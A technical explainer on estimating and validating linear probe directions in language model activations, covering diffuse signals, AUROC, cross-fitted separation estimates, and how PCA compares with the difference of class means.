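# Estimating and certifying linear probe directions when a signal is spread across many components

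## What a probe direction is and what is claimed for it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a neural network's activations to score some property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a film review is favourable. Researchers first built probes to learn what information a trained network contains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when many studies looked for sentence length, syntactic categories or semantic roles in the layers of language models.

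Probes have since moved into deployment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites probes that flag deception and high-stakes conversations, and others that already monitor production systems for misuse. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits them with often catching such cases earlier than classifiers that work from the text. A company that relies on a probe needs to know what it responds to, which high accuracy alone does not establish.

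### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of d numbers, called the activation, x. In large models, d is in the thousands. To get a single vector for the whole text, a researcher can take the activation at the last token or average the activations over all the tokens.

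The routine, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it, is to pick a layer, record the activations for a set of labelled inputs and train an ordinary linear classifier on them. Training yields a vector w with one weight for each of the d numbers. This is the probe direction, and the score of a new review is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

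The score is how far x lies along the direction of w. Doubling w doubles every score but leaves the ranking of the reviews unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the direction of w. The probe classifies a review by comparing its score to a threshold.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) estimated a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They wrote toy reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was…"), filling the gaps with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones. They recorded the activation at the adjective and fitted a direction by several methods. The simplest was to subtract the average activation of the negative reviews from the average of the positive ones. They then scored tokens from ordinary web text and asked GPT-4 to label a sample.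 For tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% of scores, the direction from the subtraction agreed with GPT-4 on positive versus negative 80% of the time, even though it was learned from a single sentence template.

### The two-class model

A model with two clouds of points covers most of the statistics of probe directions. Suppose there are n reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The activations of the positive reviews scatter around one mean and those of the negative reviews around another, and the mean difference δ is the first mean minus the second. Within each class, activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the label, such as length, subject or writing style. This variation is described by the within-class covariance Σ, a d × d matrix, which is the same for both classes in this model. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence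 rules*, analyse this set-up with gene-expression data in mind. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, apply it to probes for demographic attributes such as gender and religion.

For a direction w of length one, the within-class variance along w is wᵀΣw. Like every covariance matrix, Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors u_i, also called principal components (PCs), and the data's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along u_i, and PC1 is the direction of greatest variance.

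Ignoring the labels gives a different matrix, the pooled covariance of all the reviews. When the classes are equal in size, each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so the pooled covariance is Σ + δδᵀ/4. Its principal components mix the sentiment difference with everything else that varies.

That "everything else" is often much larger. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared a probe direction for true versus false statements with the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. Across five tasks, the truth direction accounted for 0.5% to 17% of the variance in the activations, and the other direction for 8.5% to 36%. A few outlier coordinates explain part of such imbalances. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the single largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17%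 across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found some models in which one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance at certain layers, and others that need hundreds of components at every layer.

How well a direction separates the classes depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter. The standardised separation along w is

separation = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw),

the gap between the two mean scores in units of the within-class standard deviation. Because Σ stands in the denominator, the direction in which activations move when sentiment changes (the pattern) need not be the direction that best reads sentiment off (the filter).

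The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive review scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between a positive and a negative score is Gaussian too, with the gap as its mean and 2σ² as its variance. The chance that this difference exceeds zero is therefore

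AUROC = Φ(separation/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A separation of 1 gives 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92 and a separation of 4 gives 0.998. Beyond that the measure is nearly blind. Hai and Li estimated separations of roughly 8 to 40 for explicit demographic words, and every one of those corresponds to an AUROC of about 1.0.

### Why a diffuse signal makes trouble

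A signal is diffuse when the mean difference is spread over many components and none of them separates the classes well alone. For example, 100 uncorrelated components might each have a within-class standard deviation of 1 and a mean that differs by 0.2 between negative and positive reviews. One component alone gives an AUROC of 0.56, where chance is 0.5. The sum of all 100 has a gap of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so the classes are 2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.92. Yet nobody could identify any single component as "sentiment" by looking at the texts that raise it.

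How spread out a signal is depends on the choice of axes. Tigges and colleagues report that their sentiment directions were not sparse, meaning that the weight was not concentrated on a few of the d raw coordinates. They expected this because nothing in the architecture ties a raw coordinate to a meaning. A direction with weight on all the raw coordinates may still lie along a single principal component, in which case the signal is spread out only in the raw coordinates.

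The other difficulty is that a researcher has to estimate δ from n labelled reviews, and the estimate has an error in every component. With 400 reviews, the standard error in each component of the example is 0.1, half the size of the true shift. With 100 components, the estimated direction still reaches an AUROC of about 0.90. If the activation instead has 8,192 components of equal variance, and only the same 100 carry the shift, the other 8,092 add error but no signal, and the AUROC drops to about 0.62.

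Fan and Fan call this noise accumulation. They proved that a classifier built from all the components can be no better than guessing, even when knowing the true means would allow perfect classification, unless the total signal is large compared with √(d/n). Their remedy is to keep only the components with the clearest differences. This suits tumour data in which a few genes matter, but it works poorly for a diffuse signal because there is no short list of components to keep.

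A difference of means accumulates less noise on real activations than in the equal-variance example, because directions along which activations barely vary add little error. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers. The noise in practice therefore depends far more on the eigenvalues of Σ than on d itself.

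### Four claims

"The probe captures sentiment" may mean any of the following:

1. The activations carry a signal for the label.
2. New data would lead to the same direction again.
3. The score follows sentiment, and not something that tends to accompany it.
4. The model itself uses the direction when it produces its output.

The evidence for a signal is the probe's score on reviews that were not used to fit it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that this score depends on the type of probe and the dataset as well as the model. Hai and Li imagine an auditor whose gender probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on matched sentence pairs ("He is a doctor", "She is a doctor"), 0.70 on a corpus in which seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a small sample with even fewer markers. The model is the same in all three cases, so no single figure is enough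 to judge it. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from earlier work that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control, such as the same probe trained on random labels. If a probe fails, that shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen place in the model.

Refitting a direction on other samples and measuring the angle between the estimates shows whether it is reproducible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences from small samples with a reference built from 500 pairs of activations. For most datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. These similarities are somewhat inflated because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs.

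A probe direction can be stable across training sets and still reflect something other than the attribute it is named for. In a model of molecules, *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes on 100 resampled training sets and found nearly identical directions for almost every chemical property, but warned against taking this as evidence that the directions were free of confounding. Confounding can also affect sentiment probes trained on reviews. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found negation words such as "not" and "never" in 64% of the negative Amazon reviews in his training data and 30% of the positive ones, so a sentiment probe could get part of its accuracy by responding to negation. Testing for this requires varying negation, the nuisance attribute, while holding sentiment fixed.

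A probe can detect information that the model does not use, since later layers may ignore what an earlier layer holds. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes activations that bear information about a property from a system that uses this information to perform its task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as settled that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. Only an intervention can show use, such as moving the activation along w and checking whether the output changes. Ying and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false statements across all their domains, but moving activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Moving them along directions specific to one domain did improve the answers.

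Certifying a probe means reporting which of these tests it passed, on which inputs and under what assumptions. Certification is not a proof. Klein makes the same point about tests for nuisances, which he considers necessary evidence for an interpretation of a score but not proof that the interpretation is valid.

### What the two-class model assumes

Four assumptions stand behind the formulas above, and data from language models strain all of them.

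- Examples are independent. Reviews written from one template share most of their words, and tokens from one text share their context, so a thousand of them hold less information than a thousand unrelated reviews. Re-splitting the data does not help: when Hai and Li treated five re-splits of one sample as separate experiments, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms 22 to 37% of the time.

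- Labels are correct. Many safety probes learn from labels that another model supplies. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a classifier named Llama-Guard-3-8B decides which outputs count as unsafe, and the probe inherits its mistakes. Texts that bear a label but no trace of the property also dilute the signal. By Hai and Li's formula, if only 30% of the texts in each class show the property, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.755, however far apart the classes lie.

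- Both classes have the same covariance. Complaints may well vary more than praise, since one reviewer objects to the plot and another to the sound. The denominator in the AUROC formula then becomes the square root of the sum of the two variances, and no single Σ describes the data.

- Scores are roughly Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) found activations at the entrance to a model's feed-forward blocks close to Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. Those tails matter for rare events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a method for estimating the probability of rare outputs collapsed in 92% of cases on the hardest data when it used a Gaussian fit to the activations, and in almost none with a heavy-tailed fit.

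The AUROC can be measured without a Gaussian assumption, but the formula that predicts it from the separation relies on one. To check the formula's assumptions, Hai and Li estimate the separation in the best direction, compute the AUROC that the formula predicts, and compare it with the measured one. If the measured AUROC is lower by more than sampling error, at least one assumption has failed, but the check doesn't identify which.

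## Measuring how widely a signal is spread

How widely a signal is spread depends on the axes used to measure it. The usual choice is the eigenvectors u_i of the within-class covariance Σ. Activations within a class are uncorrelated along these axes, so a researcher can add up the components' separate contributions without double counting.

### Shares of length and shares of separation

The projection u_i·δ is the gap between the class means along component i. Dividing its square by the squared length of δ gives that component's share of the shift:

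e_i = (u_i·δ)² / ‖δ‖².

The shares e_i add up to 1, and the effective number of components, 1/Σe_i², summarizes them in one number. It equals 1 if δ lies along a single eigenvector, and k if δ is spread equally over k eigenvectors. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, applies the same formula to the eigenvalues λ_i to count the directions that carry variance. This count is called the participation ratio.

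A component with a large share of the length may still separate the classes poorly. Its standardised separation is

s_i = (u_i·δ) / √λ_i.

The best linear probe gives component i the weight (u_i·δ)/λ_i. Its gap and its within-class variance then both equal Σs_i², so the total separation is √(Σs_i²). The sum under the root equals δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means. Neuroscientists use a closely related quantity, linear Fisher information, to measure how well a population of neurons distinguishes two similar stimuli. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* defines it in the same form, with the rate of change of each neuron's average response in place of δ.

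This section and the sections on estimation use the same numerical example. Activations have 100 components with variances λ_i = 1/i, so the first has a variance of 1 and the last a variance of 0.01. The separation is 0.3 on every component, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, from 0.3 on the first component to 0.03 on the last. Each component alone gives an AUROC of 0.58. The best combination of all 100 has a separation of √(100 × 0.09) = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98.

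| Components used, largest variance first | Share of δ's squared length | Share of squared separation | AUROC of best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 56% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 25 | 74% | 25% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 87% | 50% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |

Measured by length, the effective number of components is about 16, and the first component alone holds a fifth of δ. Measured by squared separation, the effective number is 100. The AUROC would stay at 0.98 if the first component were dropped, so a component's share of the length is a poor guide to how much is lost without it. The mean difference, used as a probe, has an AUROC of only 0.81 because it weights components by length.

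A report of how diffuse a signal is should include both profiles and a curve that relies less on the two-class model. The curve plots AUROC on the held-out reviews against k, using a probe fitted to the first k components of the training reviews. It rises steeply and then levels off if the signal is concentrated, but climbs slowly, like the last column of the table, if the signal is diffuse.

With real data, noise accumulation can also make the curve fall. Suppose the activation has 4,096 components, only the first 100 carry the example's signal, and the researcher knows Σ but must estimate δ from 1,000 reviews. The expected AUROC is 0.98 at k = 100 but falls to about 0.90 at k = 4,096, so the right-hand end of the curve understates the signal. Choosing the k with the highest AUROC on the held-out reviews overstates it a little, so the researcher should choose k using the training data.

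### Low variance is a separate property

The number of components that share a signal is separate from how much variance those components have, though discussions of diffuse signals often confuse the two. A signal that lies entirely along the hundredth component of the running example has an effective number of 1, although that component holds only 0.2% of the within-class variance. A signal shared equally by the ten largest components is spread out, even though those components have the highest variance. In the running example, the components' variance makes no difference to the curve. The last 50 components hold 13% of the variance and reach the same AUROC as the first 50, 0.93.

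Low variance and wide spread also need different remedies. Whitening equalises the within-class variance, which brings a low-variance signal up to the scale of the rest, but it does not reduce the number of weights that a researcher has to estimate for a widely spread signal.

Low variance doesn't mean that a component is unimportant to the model either. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy found that two directions hold 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along both didn't worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Keeping only the 32 directions of greatest variance, which hold about 99% of it, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 29 to 269. These results concern next-token prediction as a whole, and a particular property such as sentiment could still lie along one of the top directions.

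### Noise looks like spread

Even if positive and negative reviews do not differ, the estimated δ has an error in every component, and these errors add up because squaring makes them positive. With n reviews split equally between the two classes, the error in u_i·δ has variance 4λ_i/n. Dividing by λ_i leaves 4/n for every component, so the estimated squared separations sum, on average, to the true total plus 4d/n.

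For d = 4,096 and n = 2,000, the surplus is 8.2, which gives a separation of 2.9 and a predicted AUROC of 0.98 even when there is no signal. The surplus also looks diffuse, because its effective number of components, by squared separation, is about d/3, or nearly 1,400. A researcher who expected a widely spread signal would therefore mistake the surplus for one.

The calculation assumes that Σ is known, and estimating it makes the overestimate larger. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* traces the overestimate to two steps, squaring the estimated mean difference and inverting the estimated covariance matrix. Both estimates are correct on average, but these steps introduce bias. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* gives the correction, which in the notation used here multiplies the naive total by (n −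 d − 3)/(n − 2) and then subtracts 4d/n.

With 400 reviews, the naive total in the running example would be about 13.4 instead of 9, which gives a separation of 3.7 instead of 3. The formula corrects the total to 9 on average. The formula assumes Gaussian activations and cannot be used when n is smaller than d, as it often is for language models, because the estimated covariance then has no inverse.

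Cross-fitting removes the surplus due to δ without a Gaussian assumption. Split the labelled reviews into two disjoint halves, A and B, compute a mean difference from each, and multiply the projections:

estimate of s_i² = (u_i·δ_A)(u_i·δ_B) / λ_i.

The errors in the two halves are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero, leaving only the true squared separation. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues should come from a third set of texts. Dividing the same product, without λ_i, by δ_A·δ_B gives the corrected share of length.

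Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, prove that this estimate is unbiased and derive its variance. They wrote with brain scans in mind, where each part of the data is a separate scanning run because measurements within a run are not independent. Reviews written from a common template are not independent either, so all reviews from one template should go into the same half.

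With d = 4,096, n = 2,000 and no signal, the naive total is 8.2, while the cross-fitted total is 0 with a standard error of 0.26 under their variance formula. If 100 of the components carry the signal of the running example, the cross-fitted total is 9 with a standard error of 0.37, which puts the separation between about 2.9 and 3.1. Splitting the data into more than two parts and multiplying each part's difference by the average difference of the other parts lowers the error further.

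Estimates for single components remain imprecise. In the same case, each true s_i² is 0.09 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and some estimates on empty components are negative. These negative values should stay in the sum, since setting them to zero would bring the bias back. Totals over blocks of components are more reliable than a ranking of individual ones. The effective number comes out too low because calculating it squares the estimates again. Multiplying two independent cross-fitted estimates avoids this, but requires splitting the labelled data into four.

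### Whose covariance supplies the axes

Everything so far has used the eigenvectors of Σ. Published studies often use another matrix, which can change the answer.

The pooled covariance includes the signal itself, through the term δδᵀ/4. If the within-class variance is 1 in every direction and the total separation is 3, the pooled variance is 3.25 along δ and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. PC1 then lies along δ, and the effective number of components is 1, because the signal's own contribution to the variance determines PC1.

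The covariance of activations on ordinary text, taken over all tokens, reflects word frequency, position and anything else that differs between tokens. It also changes greatly from layer to layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the first principal component's share of the variance in Pythia-160M, a small open model, from 65,705 activations. The share is 5% at the embedding, about 93% in layers 3 to 5 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stays between 3.7% and 5.1% throughout, so the peak comes from training.

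Quemy found a similar collapse in the middle layers of three Qwen models, with participation ratios of 1.02 to 1.09, but none at the three depths he examined in the smaller Pythia-70m. Even two sizes of one model family can differ, so the axes must come from the model and layer that the probe reads. Where PC1 holds 93% of the variance, every direction orthogonal to it counts as low-variance, so the label is of very little use.

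### Evidence from word pairs

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) made the broadest measurement of where concept directions lie, covering 27 concepts in 17 models. Each concept, such as male versus female, country versus capital or a verb ending, was defined by between 4 and 228 word pairs. To find a concept's direction in a model, they subtracted the final-layer activation of one word from that of its partner and averaged over the pairs. They measured the resulting directions along the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the unembedding, the table of vectors that a model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

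The spectral centre of mass measures where a direction lies among the eigenvectors, ordered from the largest eigenvalue down. It is the fraction of total variance held by the leading eigenvectors whose shares e_i of the direction's squared length add up to one half. It averaged 0.93 for concepts, so half of a typical concept's squared length lay in the lowest-variance directions, which together hold 7% of the total variance.

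For comparison, random directions score 0.76. This exceeds 0.5 because a random direction has half its squared length in the first half of the eigenvectors, which hold about three quarters of the variance. In the running example, a random direction would score 0.87 and δ only 0.50, so by this measure the signal leans towards high variance, although every component separates the classes equally well. The spectral centre of mass thus describes where a direction's squared length lies among the eigenvectors. It doesn't measure spread, since a concept lying along one low-variance eigenvector would score close to 1.

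There are also large differences between models behind the average. The gap between concepts and random directions averages 0.24 in the nine Qwen models and 0.09 in the other eight of the 17. It is only 0.001 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, concepts are slightly or clearly on the high-variance side of random directions.

Subtracting paired words cancels whatever they share, which could by itself remove high-variance components. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two other ways of finding the directions:

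- Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, supplied concept directions in three models.
- Logistic-regression probes supplied them in two models. In a third the probes failed, with an accuracy of 50% on 25 of the 27 concepts.

Acharya and colleagues report that both probes and autoencoders find low-variance directions, based on a second index that is negative when a direction leans towards low variance. Random directions also have negative values on this index, from −0.16 to −0.21 in the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the index was −0.185 for the probes and −0.175 for random directions, a difference so small that the probes add little support. The autoencoder evidence looks stronger in the two Gemma models (−0.23 to −0.28) than in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.19), but the published baselines for this index cover only Qwen.

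Two further points limit what the result shows about probes. First, the models processed each word in isolation, while a sentiment or deception probe is applied to words in context. Second, the unembedding matrix describes how vocabulary vectors vary but contains no information about how activations vary within a class, so a small eigenvalue there does not imply a large standardised separation. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that axes taken from activations may have a different structure.

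*From Stories to Features* (2026) did use activations, projecting those of the tokens in 32 held-out stories onto about 1,000 directions per block of the model, including 64 concept vectors built from differences of means. Activations varied more along the concept vectors than along random directions. The comparison with random came out the opposite way for Acharya and colleagues, but the two findings do not contradict each other, because the studies used different concepts, texts and axes. Sampling error may explain part of the result, since errors in a mean difference are largest along the directions where activations vary most, and a comparison with random directions does not remove them.

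### Evidence from language identity

The language of a text is the clearest case of a signal outside the high-variance components. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) recorded activations from 21 models for 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify the language from the whole activation, one from the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, and one from the remaining components. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1.

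In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the probe on the high-variance components fell to about 0.09, while the probe on the remainder reached 0.99. The probe on the whole activation never dropped below 0.96. The high-variance components came from the pooled covariance, which includes the differences between languages and so makes those differences more likely to appear in these components. Since they don't appear there, the differences between languages are small compared with the variation that dominates those layers.

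This also affects an existing measure of how much a model shares its representations across languages, which uses only the 98% subspace. The measure reported high sharing in exactly these layers because the subspace excludes the information that distinguishes the languages.

No such reversal appeared in the OPT and XGLM families, where the high-variance components carried the language signal at every layer. The sizes of the subspaces help explain the difference. At the layers Holmström and colleagues singled out for each model, 98% of the variance took up 3,477 of 4,096 components in OPT-6.7B and 1,702 of 2,048 in XGLM-4.5B, so almost any signal would overlap with them. In the models with a reversal, 98% of the variance took up only two components. The probe on the remainder therefore had between about 1,000 and 5,000 components to draw on, and its accuracy of 0.99 could come from a signal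 that occupies a handful of them or nearly all.

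## Principal components or the difference of class means

A researcher who knows how widely a signal is spread must still choose a direction to use as a probe. The simplest choice is the difference between the class means. Another common choice is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the data vary most. The two directions are often similar when the signal is strong and concentrated, but they can be nearly perpendicular when it is diffuse, because PC1 depends on the total variance, including variance unrelated to the signal.

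### Sampling error of the mean difference

With n/2 reviews in each class, the error in each class mean has covariance 2Σ/n. The two errors are independent, so the error in the estimated mean difference has covariance 4Σ/n and an expected squared length of 4/n times the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ.

In the running example, the eigenvalues sum to 5.19 and the squared length of δ is 0.467. With 400 reviews, the expected squared error is 0.052. The estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the true mean difference, and its AUROC on new reviews is about 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the true mean difference. With 100 reviews, the cosine similarity is about 0.83 and the AUROC is about 0.76.

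A few hundred reviews are therefore enough to estimate δ well in this example. Collecting more would not close the larger gap, between 0.81 and the best linear probe's 0.98.

Matched pairs reduce the sampling error in the difference of class means. A researcher can write each review twice, once with "superb" and once with "dreadful", so that both versions share their topic, length and style. If the two versions have a correlation of 0.9 along every component, the variance of their difference is 0.2λ_i on component i, compared with 2λ_i for two unrelated reviews. The variance of the estimated mean difference also falls to a tenth, as if the researcher had collected ten times as many unrelated reviews. However, the pairs usually cover a narrower range of texts.

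### Equal means leave a linear probe nothing to use

The mean difference also matters for a theoretical reason. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear predictor can achieve lower expected loss than a constant guess only if the class means differ. The theorem covers every non-negative loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most probes.

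The proof has two halves:

- Suppose the class means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for both classes. A constant predictor could make that same prediction everywhere, so the linear predictor cannot beat the best constant.
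- Suppose the means differ. Start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy loss and give the activations a small weight. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the mean difference, so a small weight vector along δ lowers the loss.

The theorem does not extend to accuracy, which is not a convex loss. For example, if every negative review scores 0 along some direction, while 90% of positive reviews score 1 and the other 10% score −9, both class means are 0. A threshold at 0.5 still classifies all the negative reviews and 90% of the positive ones correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. This requires outliers or classes with differently shaped distributions. In the two-class model, where both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, classes with equal means have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart.

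Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to derive a method for erasing a property from activations. A linear map P removes all linearly available information about a two-class label exactly when Pδ = 0. Many maps satisfy this condition, including the ordinary projection that deletes the component of each activation along δ. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. It whitens them, projects out the mean difference and undoes the whitening. After Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, logistic regression could recover gender only at chance level. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted a person's profession from the same activations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

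Deleting a single direction is therefore always enough for a property with two values. The theorem guarantees this for any pair of classes, so a successful deletion is not evidence that the model stores the property in one dimension. In the running example, projecting out δ closes the gaps between the class means on all 100 components.

The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the means. If a researcher estimates δ from 400 reviews in the running example and projects out the estimate, a gap remains between the true means. The best probe for exploiting this gap would have a separation of about 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.75 on new reviews. A probe trained after erasure can therefore succeed because the erased direction was slightly wrong, even though the theorem holds.

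### When PC1 follows the signal

The pooled covariance is Σ + δδᵀ/4, so the class difference adds ‖δ‖²/4 to the variance along δ. Whether this makes δ the direction of greatest variance depends on the variance along other directions.

The condition is simplest when δ lies along one eigenvector of Σ. Let v be the within-class variance along it and s the separation, so that ‖δ‖² = s²v. The pooled variance along δ is v(1 + s²/4), and PC1 points along δ only if this exceeds the largest variance in any other direction. If a nuisance such as review length has variance 10v, s must be greater than 6, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.9999 along δ. With any weaker signal, PC1 points along the length direction and has an AUROC of 0.5 for sentiment, however many reviews are collected.

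When δ has a part along several eigenvectors, PC1 lies between δ and the directions of high within-class variance. In the running example, the class difference contributes 0.117 to the variance, while the first component has a within-class variance of 1. PC1 has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with that component and an AUROC of 0.59. If every gap were three times as large, PC1 would reach an AUROC of 0.94 and the mean difference 0.995. These are population values, so more data would not improve them.

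Suppose instead that the within-class variance is σ² in every direction, which removes all competition from nuisances. With unlimited data, PC1 would then equal δ for any signal at all. With limited data the outcome depends on two ratios:

γ = d/n and r = ‖δ‖²/(4σ²).

The first is the number of components per review. The second is the variance that the class difference adds along δ, relative to the within-class variance. When d and n are both large, the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is

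1/(1 + γ/r) for the mean difference,

(1 − γ/r²)/(1 + γ/r) for PC1, if r > √γ, and zero otherwise.

The first formula follows from the sampling error above, since the error has an expected squared length of 4σ²γ and is nearly perpendicular to δ. The second is a standard result for the spiked covariance model, in which one direction has extra variance and all the others have equal variance. PC1 starts to carry information at a point called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

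The threshold exists because noise in a finite sample is never equal in all directions. With 4,096 components and 2,000 reviews, γ is 2.05, and noise alone produces a direction whose sample variance is about σ²(1 + √γ)², or 5.9σ². A true signal appears as the largest component only if its sample variance exceeds this, which requires r > √γ, here 1.43. The table below shows the consequences for these values of d and n.

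| r | AUROC of true δ | Cosine, mean difference | Cosine, PC1 | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At the threshold, the true direction has an AUROC of about 0.95. PC1 can therefore miss a property that a well-chosen probe would detect almost perfectly, even when no nuisance competes with it. The mean difference has no such threshold and gets worse gradually as the signal weakens, because the labels specify which reviews to average.

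The comparison is less one-sided if unlabelled reviews are easy to get. At r = 1, PC1 needs about 8,100 reviews to reach the cosine that the mean difference achieves with 2,000, but it needs labels only to settle which end of the direction is positive. However, the variance of real activations differs greatly across directions, and competition from high-variance nuisances usually matters more than the threshold.

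### Centring, pairs and signs

"PCA" can refer to several procedures that treat the mean difference differently. The version analysed above runs PCA on the activations themselves. Many studies of language models instead take pairs of texts, subtract the negative text's activation from the positive text's, and run PCA on the differences.

Let Σ_D be the covariance of these differences across pairs. Their mean is δ, which is what the researcher wants, but standard PCA software first centres its input by subtracting the mean. This removes δ and leaves only Σ_D, so PC1 is the direction in which the differences vary most across pairs.

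Without centring, the software uses the matrix Σ_D + δδᵀ, which keeps the signal. Reversing the order of a random half of the pairs before subtracting has the same effect with ordinary PCA. This turns δ into −δ for those pairs, so the differences average roughly zero and centring removes little. With 100 pairs, the leftover mean is typically a tenth of δ, and subtracting it removes about 1% of the signal's contribution.

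Uncentred differences have an advantage over raw activations because subtracting within matched pairs cancels the variation they share. If Σ_D is 0.2Σ, as in the example with a correlation of 0.9, the signal's weight relative to the nuisances is 20 times as large as in the pooled covariance. The table applies each version to the running example, assuming unlimited data.

| Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
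| PC1 of centred differences | 0.58 |
| PC1 of activations | 0.59 |
| PC1 of uncentred differences, unrelated pairs | 0.61 |
| PC1 of uncentred differences, matched pairs | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.81 |
| Best linear probe | 0.98 |

Even with well-matched pairs, PCA does not outperform the mean difference in this example. As the matching improves, PC1 of the uncentred differences approaches δ, which the researcher could compute directly by averaging those same differences.

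The software developer bamdad ran into the centring problem with repeng, an open-source library for extracting directions from language models. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varied the subject of the negative prompt, so all the variation among the differences came from the negatives. The library's centred PCA therefore returned the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, and its direction had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with that component at every layer. PCA directions from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference.

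This report comes from one developer, bamdad, who limits it to prompts of this form. The algebra is more general, but centring does less harm if the strength of the property varies between pairs. For example, if one pair contrasts "superb" with "dreadful" and another contrasts "decent" with "dull", the differences vary along δ. Subtracting their mean does not remove this variation, but there is no guarantee that it is large enough to dominate Σ_D.

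The same post reports a second fault, in the library's default setting. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, it selected a randomised algorithm without a fixed seed, so identical inputs gave a different direction on every run. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between directions from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. A researcher could easily mistake this variation for instability in the model. Computing the decomposition exactly removes it.

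Representation engineering, an approach to reading and controlling concepts inside language models, relies on PCA for much of its reading. Zou, who led the paper that introduced it, has said that its procedure, linear artificial tomography (LAT), uses PCA without any labels in many settings. The version of PCA depends on how the user prepares the data. The PCA routine in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), adapted from the original code for another project, centres its input before fitting. It leaves the pairing and subtraction to other code, and it accepts labels that record which member of each pair is positive, so the order within pairs can vary. Centring removes δ if the positive text always comes first, but not if the user mixes the order before subtracting. Anyone reproducing a direction from such code should therefore check the order of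 the pairs as well as the PCA settings.

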